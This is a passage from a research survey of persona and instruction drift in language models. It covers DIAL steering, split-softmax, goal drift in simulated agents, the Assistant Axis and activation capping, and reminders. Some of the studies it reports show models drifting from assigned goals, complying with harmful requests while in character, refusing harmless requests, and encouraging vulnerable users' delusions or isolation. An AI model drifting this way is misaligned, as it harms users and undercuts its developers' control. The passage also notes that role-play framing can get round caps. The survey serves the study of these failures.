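In the first two experiments, the trait persisted under the most effective methods, but text quality was a problem. *DIAL* (2026) describes a case where the trait faded. DIAL is a small network attached to a frozen model. It takes an instruction, such as a concept to work into the replies, and edits the activation at one layer for every token. Like target steering, it raises an activation to a threshold only when the activation is below it, but it computes a new direction and threshold for each token.

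The network learns from the model's own response to a prompt. For each strength α, the training target is

p(α) ∝ p(plain)^(1−α) · p(prompted)^α

where p(plain) and p(prompted) are the probabilities of the next token without and with the instruction. At α = 1 the target matches ordinary prompting. At α = 2 it becomes p(prompted)²/p(plain), which favours the instruction more strongly. If the instruction raises one word from 1% to 10% and leaves another at 10%, the two are equally likely under the prompt, but at α = 2 the first is ten times as likely as the second.

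The researchers tested Gemma-2-9B on 100 concepts absent from DIAL's training data. They combined ten separate requests into one conversation and kept all the replies in the context. DIAL steered every turn at α = 2, while the comparison prompt gave the instruction only in the first message. Judges rated the concept from 0 to 2.

| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL at every token | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 |
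| Instruction in first message | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |

By turn 10, the prompted model was close to the unsteered one, which scored 0.16. DIAL did better but still lost more than half of its effect, and about half of that loss came between the first and second turns. From turn 2 on, DIAL scored 0.65 points lower than it did on the same requests asked alone, so harder requests later in the conversation don't explain the loss.

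Damaged text is probably not the main cause either. The overall score combines the scores for concept, fluency and relevance, and is zero if any of them is zero. The overall score was 0.75 at turn 10, slightly above the concept score, so few replies can have expressed the concept in unreadable text.

The fading seems to come from DIAL's training, which used only single requests. When half of the training requests were preceded by one to four unrelated turns, the overall score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns, though training took about three times as much computing time. The unrelated turns taught the network to handle a longer history, which removed most of the fading. The length of the context therefore looks like a more likely cause than anything specific to the steered replies.

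The comparison with prompting overstates steering's advantage. The prompted model's score had already fallen by more than half by the second request, but someone who puts an instruction in one message and then asks about something else may not expect the instruction to still apply. When every message included the instruction, prompting alone scored 1.27 at turn 10, and prompting combined with DIAL scored 1.62. In the test by Xenos and colleagues, a system prompt that asked for the concept "throughout your responses" also kept its effect better.

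*What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026) found that steering had no clear advantage over prompting across 30 turns. The study steered models towards occupational roles and compared how quickly each condition lost the role on the same 18 conversations. Steering did not slow the decline more than prompting did, and every condition declined with Qwen at a temperature of 1.0. Steering was 13.3 percentage points ahead over the last five turns, but the researchers chose that period after seeing the first results and call the lead suggestive.

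A slow decline can be misleading when the starting score is low. In the study, one condition declined more slowly than prompting, but its success rate had started at 11.1%, compared with 44.4% for prompting, so it had less room to fall. Similarly, in the 20-turn test, RepE's fluency fell by 33 points and CAA's by 52, but RepE's had started at only 39%.

### Fading control and growing damage call for opposite remedies

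A fading effect and a growing side effect can look alike in a combined score. In the experiment by Xenos and colleagues, the share of replies that were both fluent and on concept fell from 93% to 80% with CCS and from 91% to 71% with the system prompt. The prompted replies were always fluent, so their entire drop came from the concept appearing less often. With CCS, the concept appeared slightly more often, and the drop came from fewer replies being fluent.

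Steering harder as the conversation goes on is the obvious remedy for an effect that fades. A side effect that grows calls for less steering, and Xenos and colleagues suggest reducing the strength over time in conversations of more than 20 turns. If a developer mistakes a growing side effect for a fading effect and raises the strength in response to a lower combined score, each reply does more new damage, and lowering the strength later won't remove the repetitive replies from the history.

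How far a developer can raise the steering strength depends on the model and the method. In the study of occupational roles, even a strength of 0.2 lowered mean coherence from 96.0 to 85.7 at a temperature of 1.0. About 8.3% of steered answers also reached the 512-token limit, compared with 1.1% of unsteered ones. At those settings, steering harder to restore a fading role could easily do more harm than good. Capping instead acts only when an activation leaves a normal range (see "Holding a model to its trained persona by capping activations").

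## A persona set once in the system prompt

The most common inference-time intervention is a few sentences in the system prompt, such as "You are a patient maths tutor" or "Always reply in French". Developers write it once and expect it to work for the whole conversation, but its effect often weakens, which researchers call instruction drift. Persona drift is when the model gradually departs from a character or role it was given or trained to have. In both cases, the developer loses an effect they wanted, as with the system prompt in the 20-turn steering test, rather than seeing a side effect grow.

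### Two chatbots with different instructions

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) made the first careful measurement of drift. Two copies of Llama 2 70B, each with its own system prompt, chatted for eight rounds, with one playing the user. The researchers wrote 100 system prompts about languages, characters, answer formats and facts to remember. Each came with a probe question and a short program that scored the answer from 0 to 1. For "Always reply in French", the probe question was what to do in London as a tourist, and the score was a language detector's confidence that the answer was in French.

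To score a round, the researchers went back to that point in the finished conversation, replaced the user's message with the probe question and had the model answer again. The probes never entered the conversation, so they couldn't remind the model of its instruction.

Over 200 conversations with random pairs of prompts, Llama's average score fell substantially within the eight rounds. GPT-3.5 followed its instructions better, but its score still dropped by 10%. The tested copy of Llama also began to follow its partner's instruction, although it never saw that instruction, only the messages written under it. Drift occurred even when the partner had no system prompt, and so no conflicting instruction.

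### Why attention to the prompt might fade

Attention weights add up to 1, so any weight on new text leaves less for the old. The system prompt's share is

π(t) = Σ α(t, j), summed over the tokens j of the system prompt

where α(t, j) is the weight that the model gives to token j when the text is t tokens long. If the model spread its attention evenly, a 200-token prompt would get 20% of it at 1,000 tokens and 2% at 10,000. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) derives this 1/t decline and treats drift as a consequence of the growing context, whatever the conversation is about.

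Li, Liu and colleagues tracked the share of attention on the system prompt in 12 conversations with the smaller Llama 2 7B and plotted it for one of the model's many attention heads. The share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies. If attention had been spread evenly across all tokens, the share would also have declined steadily within each reply.

Their explanation of the steps uses a simplified transformer that has only the attention operation:

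1. The activations of the system prompt's tokens point in similar directions and so lie inside a narrow cone.
2. Attention adds up earlier activations with positive weights. If the model's matrices also keep vectors inside the cone, every token that the model writes stays in or very near it. The reply adds no new directions to compete with the prompt, so the share stays level.
3. The user's words come from outside and can point elsewhere, which widens the cone. The prompt's part of the cone shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^(d₂ − d₁), where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of dimensions before and after, and ε is a tolerance below 1. With ε at 0.1, three new dimensions would shrink it about a thousandfold.

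This theory describes the directions that tokens can take, not the attention weights, so its link to π(t) is only an analogy. The researchers acknowledge that the measurements show only that attention and adherence fall together.

### Split-softmax and its rivals

If the model pays too little attention to the prompt, a developer could force it to pay more. Split-softmax rescales the weights in every attention operation:

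α′(j) = α(j) · π^k / π for tokens in the system prompt

α′(j) = α(j) · (1 − π^k) / (1 − π) for all other tokens

Split-softmax raises the prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, and the weights still add up to 1. The exponent k lies between 0 and 1, where 1 changes nothing and smaller values have more effect. With k at 0.5, a share of 40% becomes 63% and 10% becomes 32%. A fourfold drop in attention therefore becomes a twofold drop, so split-softmax slows the decay without stopping it.

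Li, Liu and colleagues compared it with two alternatives. One repeats the system prompt before some or all of the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference, using the same formula as DIAL's training target. Stronger settings of all three improved adherence but lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so a fair comparison uses settings that lower accuracy by the same amount.

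| Method | When it works best | Practical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Split-softmax | Early rounds | Access to the model's attention weights |
| Repeating the system prompt | Later rounds | Space in the context |
| Classifier-free guidance | First round, then weakens | Running the model twice |

For the same loss of accuracy, split-softmax matched or beat the other two methods on adherence. But the comparison covered only five system prompts, one model and eight rounds. Repetition was also ahead by the last round, and the later rounds matter more for a long chat. Repetition is also the only one of the three methods that most developers can use with a hosted model (see "Reminders inserted during long conversations").

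The success of split-softmax doesn't prove that fading attention causes drift. Amplifying the prompt would probably improve adherence whatever was competing with it.

### Characters over a hundred rounds

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The system prompts assigned fictional characters such as HAL 9000. Half of the dialogues were interviews about the character, and the rest were ordinary requests, such as for recipes or travel plans. The study cut each dialogue off at ten points and asked the same test questions at each.

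The models drifted from their personas as the dialogues went on, and they drifted faster when handling ordinary requests, even after the researchers controlled for the number of tokens. Larger models drifted less, but even the largest did not fully hold the persona. The dialogues fit comfortably within every model's context limit, so the system prompt remained in context throughout.

The replies became more like those of the same model without a persona, rather than becoming incoherent. The number of word patterns that distinguished the two fell by 41%. Some of the persona's side effects also faded. Models in character at first complied with more harmful requests than the same models without a persona, but their refusal rate rose towards the level without a persona over the dialogue. In the interviews, they also became better at following general instructions. Both the intended effect and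 some of its side effects therefore shrank instead of compounding.

One side effect grew during the interviews, with models in character increasingly refusing harmless requests. When a user asked how to stage a massacre for a TV show, Gemma 3 27B gave a vivid answer at the start and refused after 102 rounds.

### Other measures of a stable persona

Whether a persona seems to fade also depends on how researchers measure it. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models with strongly expressed personas rated themselves about the same at turn 18 as at turn 6, with an average change of 0.2 points. But observers' ratings of what the models wrote fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the format of the persona prompt. So a model can still describe its persona correctly after it has partly stopped expressing it.

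A persona can also become more extreme. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had models play patients and fill in a symptom questionnaire. Scores barely varied between separate conversations, but over nine neutral exchanges they rose in four of five models. This suggests that not every persona fades towards a mild default. However, the models' answers without a persona covered nearly the whole scale, so some models may have been moving towards a high default.

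Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, studied how much a model's answers vary rather than whether they drift steadily in one direction. They gave open models personality questionnaires, asking the questions either separately or one after another with the earlier answers in the context. Keeping the history made answers much more variable in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters and less variable in the four larger ones. Changing the order of the questions could also shift a model's apparent personality considerably.

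*CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues) found that conversation history made the answers of seven models more consistent, which it attributes to learning from examples in the context. The two results are compatible if larger models are better at continuing the pattern of their earlier answers. But both studies rely on questionnaires, and the self-ratings in *Stable Personas* suggest that questionnaires can miss changes in behaviour.

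### The trained persona in long coding sessions

Models also have a persona from training, the helpful and rather impersonal assistant, and it can drift without any instruction about a character. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this drift with 57 real sessions that developers had recorded while using the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, mostly for software work. The sessions ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns.

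The researchers copied the context at chosen points, told the model to set the task aside, and asked an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" They then discarded the copy. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). An answer that disclaimed any preference scored 3, and one that simply chose Python scored 0. For comparison, the same model answered after meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure. The drift gap is

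gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

In the main comparison, 23 models from 10 organisations read the same 1,242-turn Claude Code session. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of them. The table shows a selection.

| Model | After filler | After real session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 120B | 2.53 | 1.70 | 0.83 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
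| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.38 | 1.73 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

Neither the developer nor the use of reasoning predicted the gap. Claude Opus 4.1 showed no drift, which Ding and colleagues consider an important puzzle, but it scored only 0.88 after filler. It was already expressing personal preferences, so its score could not fall much further. The gap also varies widely among newer models. In tests from September 2026, it was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

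Across all 57 sessions, the gap was already there at the first checkpoint and later shrank slightly, so the drift did not build up over the session. The timing differed between the two Claude models. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one agent step, which is a single action or message (a turn can contain many). Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap after five steps and a gap of 0.68 after 25.

This may explain why summarising the history doesn't reliably undo the drift. When the context fills up, coding agents replace older messages with a summary, a step called compaction. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by −0.03 on average, which is too small to distinguish from no change. If a few steps of coding can cause drift, the summary and the messages after it could easily cause it too. Shuffled messages and sessions from unrelated projects shifted the answers by about the same amount, so the details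 that a summary removes don't seem to matter.

A reminder was far more effective. It consisted of two short exchanges, about 78 tokens in total, which stated that the model was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and demonstrated a one-line answer. Claude Sonnet 5's average score rose from 1.54 to 2.91, and the effect was nearly as large 100 messages later. Giving the same instructions twice, once before the session and once just before the question, produced a score of 2.99. The reminder practically supplies the answer to a question about preferences, so these results are less surprising than they look. Similarly structured exchanges about unrelated matters, such as unit conversions, also raised the score, to between 1.90 and 2.16.

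On tests with strict output formats, the reminder raised the success rate from 82.1% to 90.2%, but the unit conversions did about as well, at 89.4%. Part of the benefit may therefore come from any short, disciplined exchange.

The measured size of the drift depends on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5 across the 57 sessions, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165, but the averages from five judges ranged from −0.116 to 0.166. The judges agreed more on which models drifted most than on how much they drifted. Measures that don't use a judge also show a change. Four Claude models were told to reply with a single command and no introduction, and they broke this rule 17.5 to 52.9 percentage points more often after a real session than after filler.

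### Fading attention or imitation?

The planted-error experiments suggest another cause of drift. If a model slips out of character once, the off-persona reply stays in its history, and the model may imitate it later. Huang and colleagues found that quirks of style, as well as errors, can spread this way from a model's earlier replies.

Fading attention and imitation of earlier replies can predict almost the same curve, as the two rows of invented numbers below show. In the first row, each turn adds text with a tenth of the prompt's influence. In the second, each reply departs from the persona by 9 points plus 86% of the previous reply's departure.

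| Adherence after | 1 turn | 2 turns | 4 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading attention | 91% | 83% | 71% | 56% |
| Imitation | 91% | 83% | 71% | 55% |

A graph of adherence over time can't show whether adherence falls because the prompt receives a smaller share of attention or because the model imitates its own earlier replies. A researcher can test this by replacing the earlier replies with on-persona ones of the same length. If only the prompt's share of attention matters, adherence should fall as before, but if the model is imitating itself, the new replies should prevent most of the fall.

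*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told a model to minimise carbon emissions, but to pursue profit for a while first. The longer the profit phase, the worse most models were at switching back. When the researchers replaced the whole phase with one repeated token, keeping the total length the same, nearly all the drift scores were much lower. Distance from the prompt alone therefore explains little of the failure, although a repeated token may attract less attention than real text.

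In a second test, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages and replaced the model's own actions with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these strings, as expected if imitation causes drift. They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulation with newer models. Every model except GPT-4o-mini stuck to its goal for 30 steps, despite messages urging it to do otherwise. But when models took over a session in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several continued the drift. The goal and the length were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the earlier actions.

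In another experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the system prompt was rewritten to demand low emissions. The conversation history was left unchanged. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit. Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models. The old goal was no longer in the prompt, so it could persist only through the conversation history. A developer who edits the system prompt in the middle of a long conversation may likewise find that the model keeps following the old instructions.

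The drift towards the partner's instruction in the two-chatbot experiment suggests that the content of the conversation also contributes to drift. If attention to the prompt only faded, a model would return to its default behaviour rather than become cheerful like its partner. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) suggests that sycophancy adds to drift, since chat training rewards replies that suit the social context.

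Attention probably still plays a part. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* reports a causal experiment that supports attention as the cause of drift, but it also cautions that attention weights are a poor guide to how much information passes through. Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a lot of weight without carrying anything specific to the prompt. These tokens often come at the start of the text, so some of the attention that Li, Liu and colleagues measured may have had nothing to do with the instruction.

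Models can usually still recall the instruction. In *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025), GPT-4o reproduced earlier instructions word for word in 61% of cases and came close in most others, yet it often failed to follow them. When Ding and colleagues put their reminder about being an AI assistant in the system prompt instead of near the question, four Claude models still showed about 80% to 90% of the improvement. An explicit instruction can therefore still work across a long context when the question directly concerns it.

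Both explanations can also apply at once. As the prompt's influence weakens, the model relies more on the conversation, so whether the persona drifts depends more on the earlier replies. If those were in character, imitating them helps keep the persona stable, which would explain why interviews preserved it better than ordinary requests. A more direct test of how much drift comes from imitation would replace off-persona replies with on-persona ones of the same length, much as Li, Li and colleagues did with placeholders.

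## Holding a model to its trained persona by capping activations

The studies of persona drift described so far judged models by what they wrote. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked at activations instead and found a direction in them that tracks how closely a reply fits the trained assistant persona. They used that direction to limit drift through activation capping, which acts only when the model moves too far from the assistant persona. They experimented on three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

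### An axis built from 275 characters

Lu and colleagues began with 275 roles, such as "editor", "consultant", "ghost" and "oracle". The model answered the same 240 questions in each role under five different system prompts, giving 1,200 answers per role. The questions invited answers that depend on character, such as what the speaker thinks of people who take credit for others' work. A judge model picked out the answers in which the model fully played the role. The researchers then averaged the activations over the tokens of those answers to get one vector per role. They got a vector for the default assistant from the same questions, using either no system prompt or one that told the model to answer as itself.

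The Assistant Axis is the difference

v = a − r

where a is the vector for the default assistant and r is the average of the vectors for the fully played roles. Each layer has its own axis. A reply's projection, or how far its activations lie along v, then measures how assistant-like it is.

A difference can be computed between any two averages, so the researchers checked whether this one was meaningful. They found the direction along which the roles varied most, without using the assistant's vector. In all three models, this direction was similar to the axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer. Evaluators and consultants were at one end and bards and ghosts at the other, with the default assistant near the evaluators' end. Steering away from the assistant end also made the models more likely to give themselves human names and life stories, and with strong steering Llama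 and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose.

### Which conversations move away from the assistant

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion about AI. They wrote five user profiles for each kind and generated 20 topics per profile, which gave 100 conversations of each kind, each up to 15 turns long. The tested models had no system prompt.

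Replies mostly stayed in the assistant's range in coding and writing conversations. They moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical conversations with all three models and all three simulated users. Llama drifted most in philosophical conversations. Gemma also drifted in some writing tasks, probably because users asked for a particular literary voice.

Part of the gap between topics is there from the start. When the researchers repeated the measurement with the direction of greatest variation between roles, some therapy-like and philosophical conversations moved steadily away from the assistant persona, while others started far from it. Some writing conversations also started far from it but moved back towards it. The later points on the curves can be based on as few as ten conversations, because some ended early.

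The finding that coding keeps a model near the assistant persona seems to conflict with the drift that Ding and colleagues found in real coding sessions. Those sessions were much longer and messier than the 15 simulated turns used for the first finding. The two studies also measured different things, since Ding and colleagues scored wording and explicitly did not assume that an internal persona had changed. A model could start naming its favourite programming language without moving far along the axis. Running both measures on the same sessions would show whether that happens.

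Lu and colleagues also tested whether distance from the assistant makes harmful replies more likely. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns, then followed each with 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply lay from the assistant end, the more often the model complied in the second turn, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. First replies near the assistant end were rarely followed by harmful ones. The role mattered too, since the model complied more often as a demon than as an angel, although the two roles lay about equally far from the assistant. The role instruction was also still in the context at the second turn, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of the first reply.

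### Does one drifting reply pull the next one further?

A declining curve could mean that each reply builds on the one before, or just that the user's messages are becoming more personal or probing. Lu and colleagues used embeddings of about 15,000 user messages per model to predict where the next reply would lie on the axis and how far it would move from the previous reply. The messages explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only about 10% of the variance in movement.

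Two extreme cases help to interpret these figures. Let y(t) be the position of reply t, and m(t) the contribution of the latest user message. Leaving out random variation,

no carry-over: y(t) = m(t)

full carry-over: y(t) = y(t−1) + m(t)

If the model's position carried over fully from one turn to the next, each message would shift the model from where it already was, so the message should predict the shift well and the resulting position poorly. The researchers found that messages predicted the position well and the shift poorly, which is evidence against the idea that small shifts simply accumulate inside the model.

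A model with no carry-over could still produce a figure as low as 0.10, because users tend to stay on a topic. In such a model the change is m(t) − m(t−1), and only the first term comes from the latest message. If successive messages were unrelated, the latest message should explain 27% to 38% of the change, about half the share of the position that it explains. When messages are related, much of the difference cancels out. A correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between the contributions of successive messages would lower the figure to 10%.

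The result is weaker evidence about any single conversation. Lu and colleagues pooled all four kinds of conversation, so differences between topics could account for much of the high R². For example, a message about a faulty script shows that the conversation is about coding, where replies lie near the assistant at every turn. A regression within each conversation that also included the position of the previous reply would better estimate carry-over.

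The researchers also note that the user's message depends on the conversation so far, so carry-over includes the effect of earlier replies on what the user writes next. Suppose a warm, slightly drifted reply encourages someone to confide more, and their next message draws the model further from the assistant persona. Drift would then build on itself even if the model responded only to the latest message. Carry-over could be close to zero when an experimenter fixes the user's messages in advance and much higher in a live chat.

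Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, provide more direct evidence that a model's earlier replies affect how it presents itself later. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had come to present itself as conscious. Without changing the text, they edited the key-value cache at the positions of the model's past replies, shifting the stored states by about 15% along the Assistant Axis at layers 32 to 47. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a language model every time with it. On 12 other questions, the edit lowered a judge's score from 5.5 to 2.1, on a scale from 0 (fully the assistant) to 9 (fully the conscious character).

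The text was the same in both conditions, so the experiment clearly demonstrates the cache path. It doesn't show how much of a persona the cache normally carries, because shifting the stored states of every past reply is itself strong steering. Beckmann and Butlin call the experiment preliminary. The result is also compatible with the regression, because a question like "who are you?" contains little information about which persona should answer, so the model may rely more on the history than it does after a detailed message about code or grief.

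In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, an earlier persona wore off gradually. A prompt put Qwen into a criminal role, and it then complied with a series of unethical requests. Ordinary requests for explanations moved it back towards the assistant persona, and after several of them it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. It complied in the other half, so the role still had some influence. This looks like partial carry-over, in which only some of the role's influence carries over from each turn to the next.

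### How capping works

Activation capping changes an activation h at a given layer by the rule

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto it, and τ is the threshold. Suppose that τ is 5. For a token with a projection of 3, the minimum of −2 and 0 is −2, so the rule adds 2v and raises the projection to 5. For a token at 6, the minimum of 1 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. The rule leaves every part of the activation that is unrelated to the axis as it was.

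The name is slightly confusing because the rule sets a lower limit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which applies the method to a model's reasoning, calls this version a floor and reserves "cap" for an upper limit. It also notes that a threshold with a stronger effect alters more of the text. The rule resembles the conditional steering of honesty described under "Steering at every turn", but it moves a token's activation only as far as the threshold.

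To choose the floor, τ, Lu and colleagues measured projections in 912,000 answers collected while mapping roles and personality traits. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and found that the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. The default assistant's average reply lies at about the same point, so a sizeable share of ordinary replies should fall below the floor and be corrected, perhaps about half if they scatter evenly around the average, though most of those corrections would be small. Anthropic, which supported the research, is therefore a little generous when it says in its summary that capping acts only when activations leave the normal range and leaves most behaviour untouched.

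The researchers also had to cap several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. The researchers report no capping results for Gemma.

### Results on single questions

The main safety test used 1,100 pairs of prompts and questions, in which the prompt assigned a harmful persona and the question was for that persona to answer. Without capping or steering, the models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without the persona. Capping lowered the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%, or roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary. Even a 60% reduction would leave the models giving harmful answers about 26% to 35% of the time.

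Lu and colleagues tested whether capping reduced the models' abilities, using 541 instruction-following tasks, 1,400 general knowledge questions, 1,000 mathematics problems and 171 questions about emotional intelligence. Performance held up overall, and some settings raised scores slightly. The researchers used these same tests to choose the best setting from many, so its scores are probably slightly inflated. Small differences may also be due to the software. In a related experiment, scores were consistently 2% to 3% lower when the researchers ran the models with vLLM instead of the slower program they had used before.

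Each of these tests is a single question, sometimes with a system prompt. They show that capping can change a reply without obvious damage, but they could not detect a side effect that grows from turn to turn. Fixed steering towards compassion also looked acceptable in single replies, and the replies became more repetitive only as the conversation continued.

### Capping through whole conversations

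The evidence from longer conversations is mostly case studies. Lu and colleagues replayed conversations that had gone wrong, using the same user messages but capping activations at every token. In one, a user became convinced that Qwen was awakening, and the uncapped model encouraged the belief even after the user mentioned worried relatives. With capping, it discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and steered the user towards healthier behaviour. In two others, uncapped Qwen and Llama encouraged increasingly isolated users to rely on them and missed or endorsed suicidal thinking. The capped models still offered support but suggested contact with other people, and Llama's replies recognised the user's distress.

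These replays suggest that capping keeps working over many turns. But because the user messages were fixed, the replays don't show how capped replies might change what the user writes and so affect later replies. The researchers found that the recorded messages still fitted the new replies reasonably well. They did not score the capped conversations for repetition or fluency, and they had already used the case studies to confirm their choice of setting, so the replays were not independent tests of it.

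Beckmann and Butlin repeated the conversation about AI consciousness but capped activations only on the tokens that Qwen wrote. The replies stayed near the assistant end of the axis throughout. The projections of the user's tokens were almost the same as in the uncapped conversation, so the altered replies had little effect on how the model processed the user's words, at least along this axis. This suggests that the user's messages keep pushing the model away from the assistant end as strongly as they would without the cap, and that the cap has to correct for them at every turn. Capping the early turns may do little to reduce the correction needed later.

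No larger test of capping over many turns seems to exist. A good start would be to run Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations on the same 100 therapy-like topics with and without capping, leaving the user free to react. Switching the cap off after turn 8 in some of the capped conversations would help show whether its effect lasts. If the next reply dropped straight to the position of an uncapped conversation, the earlier capped replies would have given no lasting protection. If the replies drifted there slowly, the earlier ones would have helped keep the model in its persona, and a developer might not need to cap every turn.

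### What a permanent floor might cost

Capping most obviously puts role-play at risk, because the axis is defined as the difference between the assistant and a model playing a character. None of the four ability tests involved fiction or sustained role-play. Requests for a specific authorial voice were among the messages that moved replies furthest from the assistant, so a cap would often take effect when someone wants a story told by an unpleasant narrator. A cap doesn't prevent all role-play. When Lu and colleagues capped the conversation with the criminal role, Qwen still accepted the role but refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives. A developer could turn the cap off for fiction, but that would give people a way around it, since many harmful requests are framed as role-play.

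A floor might also narrow a model's emotional range. Lu and colleagues steered two base models, which had no chat training, towards the assistant and asked them to complete sentences such as "I would describe myself as". Llama mentioned traits like creativity and curiosity less often. Gemma became less likely to call itself energetic or outgoing, but also less likely to call itself anxious or impatient. The steering was constant, so capping might have a milder effect. Scores on the test of emotional intelligence showed no clear loss, but the test doesn't measure whether a capped model would sound detached or repeat the same advice in the tenth turn of a painful conversation. Lu and colleagues don't claim that the capped replies to vulnerable users were ideal.

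Capping may also have side effects that are harder to anticipate. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tested how steering one behaviour affects others and found a measurable effect in 33% to 50% of pairs, depending on the model. In Gemma 3 4B, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed only nine. Steering along random directions had almost no effect, so the changes were not just noise. The study did not test capping, which alters fewer tokens, but four benchmarks would miss most side effects of this kind.

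The best independent check of the axis also found a problem with using a fixed threshold. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B in English with only 30 roles and 50 questions. It closely matched the original, with a cosine similarity of 0.964. Steering towards the assistant again reduced harmful answers, from 51.1% to 22.9% on harmful requests framed as role-play in nine languages.

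But when they rebuilt the axis in 30 other languages, its similarity to the English one ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. They also compared each language's default state, the average activation when the model answers as itself, with the threshold that Lu and colleagues had set using English text. Only the English default was above the threshold. In the other 30 languages, the cap would raise the activation even for an average ordinary reply, and the correction would tend to be largest in languages with little text on the web.

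For someone chatting in Swahili, the cap would therefore work much like constant steering, pushing activations at nearly every turn along a direction that fits the language poorly. Yoo and colleagues measured positions but did not run the cap, so nobody knows how much it would degrade the replies. They suggest calibrating the threshold separately for each language. The English and Swahili axes match only weakly, so the direction may need recalibrating too.

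## Reminders inserted during long conversations

Capping requires access to a model's activations, but anyone who can send the model text can restate an instruction partway through a conversation. Repeating the system prompt worked well in the later rounds of the two-chatbot experiment, and a short reminder undid most of the persona drift in coding sessions. How often a developer has to repeat a reminder depends partly on whether drift would otherwise keep growing. If it levels off by itself, a few reminders might be enough. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) argues that drift does level off, and that reminders lower the level it settles at.

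### Measuring drift against GPT-4.1

Dongre and colleagues define drift as the difference between the model under test and GPT-4.1, which serves as a stand-in for a model that sticks to its goal. Both models read the same conversation, and the researchers compare their probabilities for the next reply:

D(t) = Σ q(y) · log(q(y) / p(y))

Here q(y) is the probability that the tested model gives to the text y at turn t, and p(y) is the probability that GPT-4.1 gives to it. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give every text the same probability, and large when the tested model gives high probability to text that GPT-4.1 finds very unlikely.

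One of the two tasks was to rewrite a passage eight times as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and within a word limit. The user kept asking for changes that conflicted with these rules, such as a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. Reminders of the rules came at turns 3 and 6.

The other task used τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents in which a language model plays the customer. Here the researchers tested the simulated customer, which had a goal and restrictions, such as booking no flight before 11 a.m. and not revealing its date of birth. They reminded it of the goal at turns 4 and 7.

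| Simulated customer | Divergence without → with reminders | Judge's score (1 to 5) without → with reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 → 5.39 (−7%) | 2.84 → 3.30 (+16%) |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 → 6.38 (−6%) | 2.86 → 3.38 (+18%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 → 6.07 (−12%) | 2.69 → 3.42 (+27%) |

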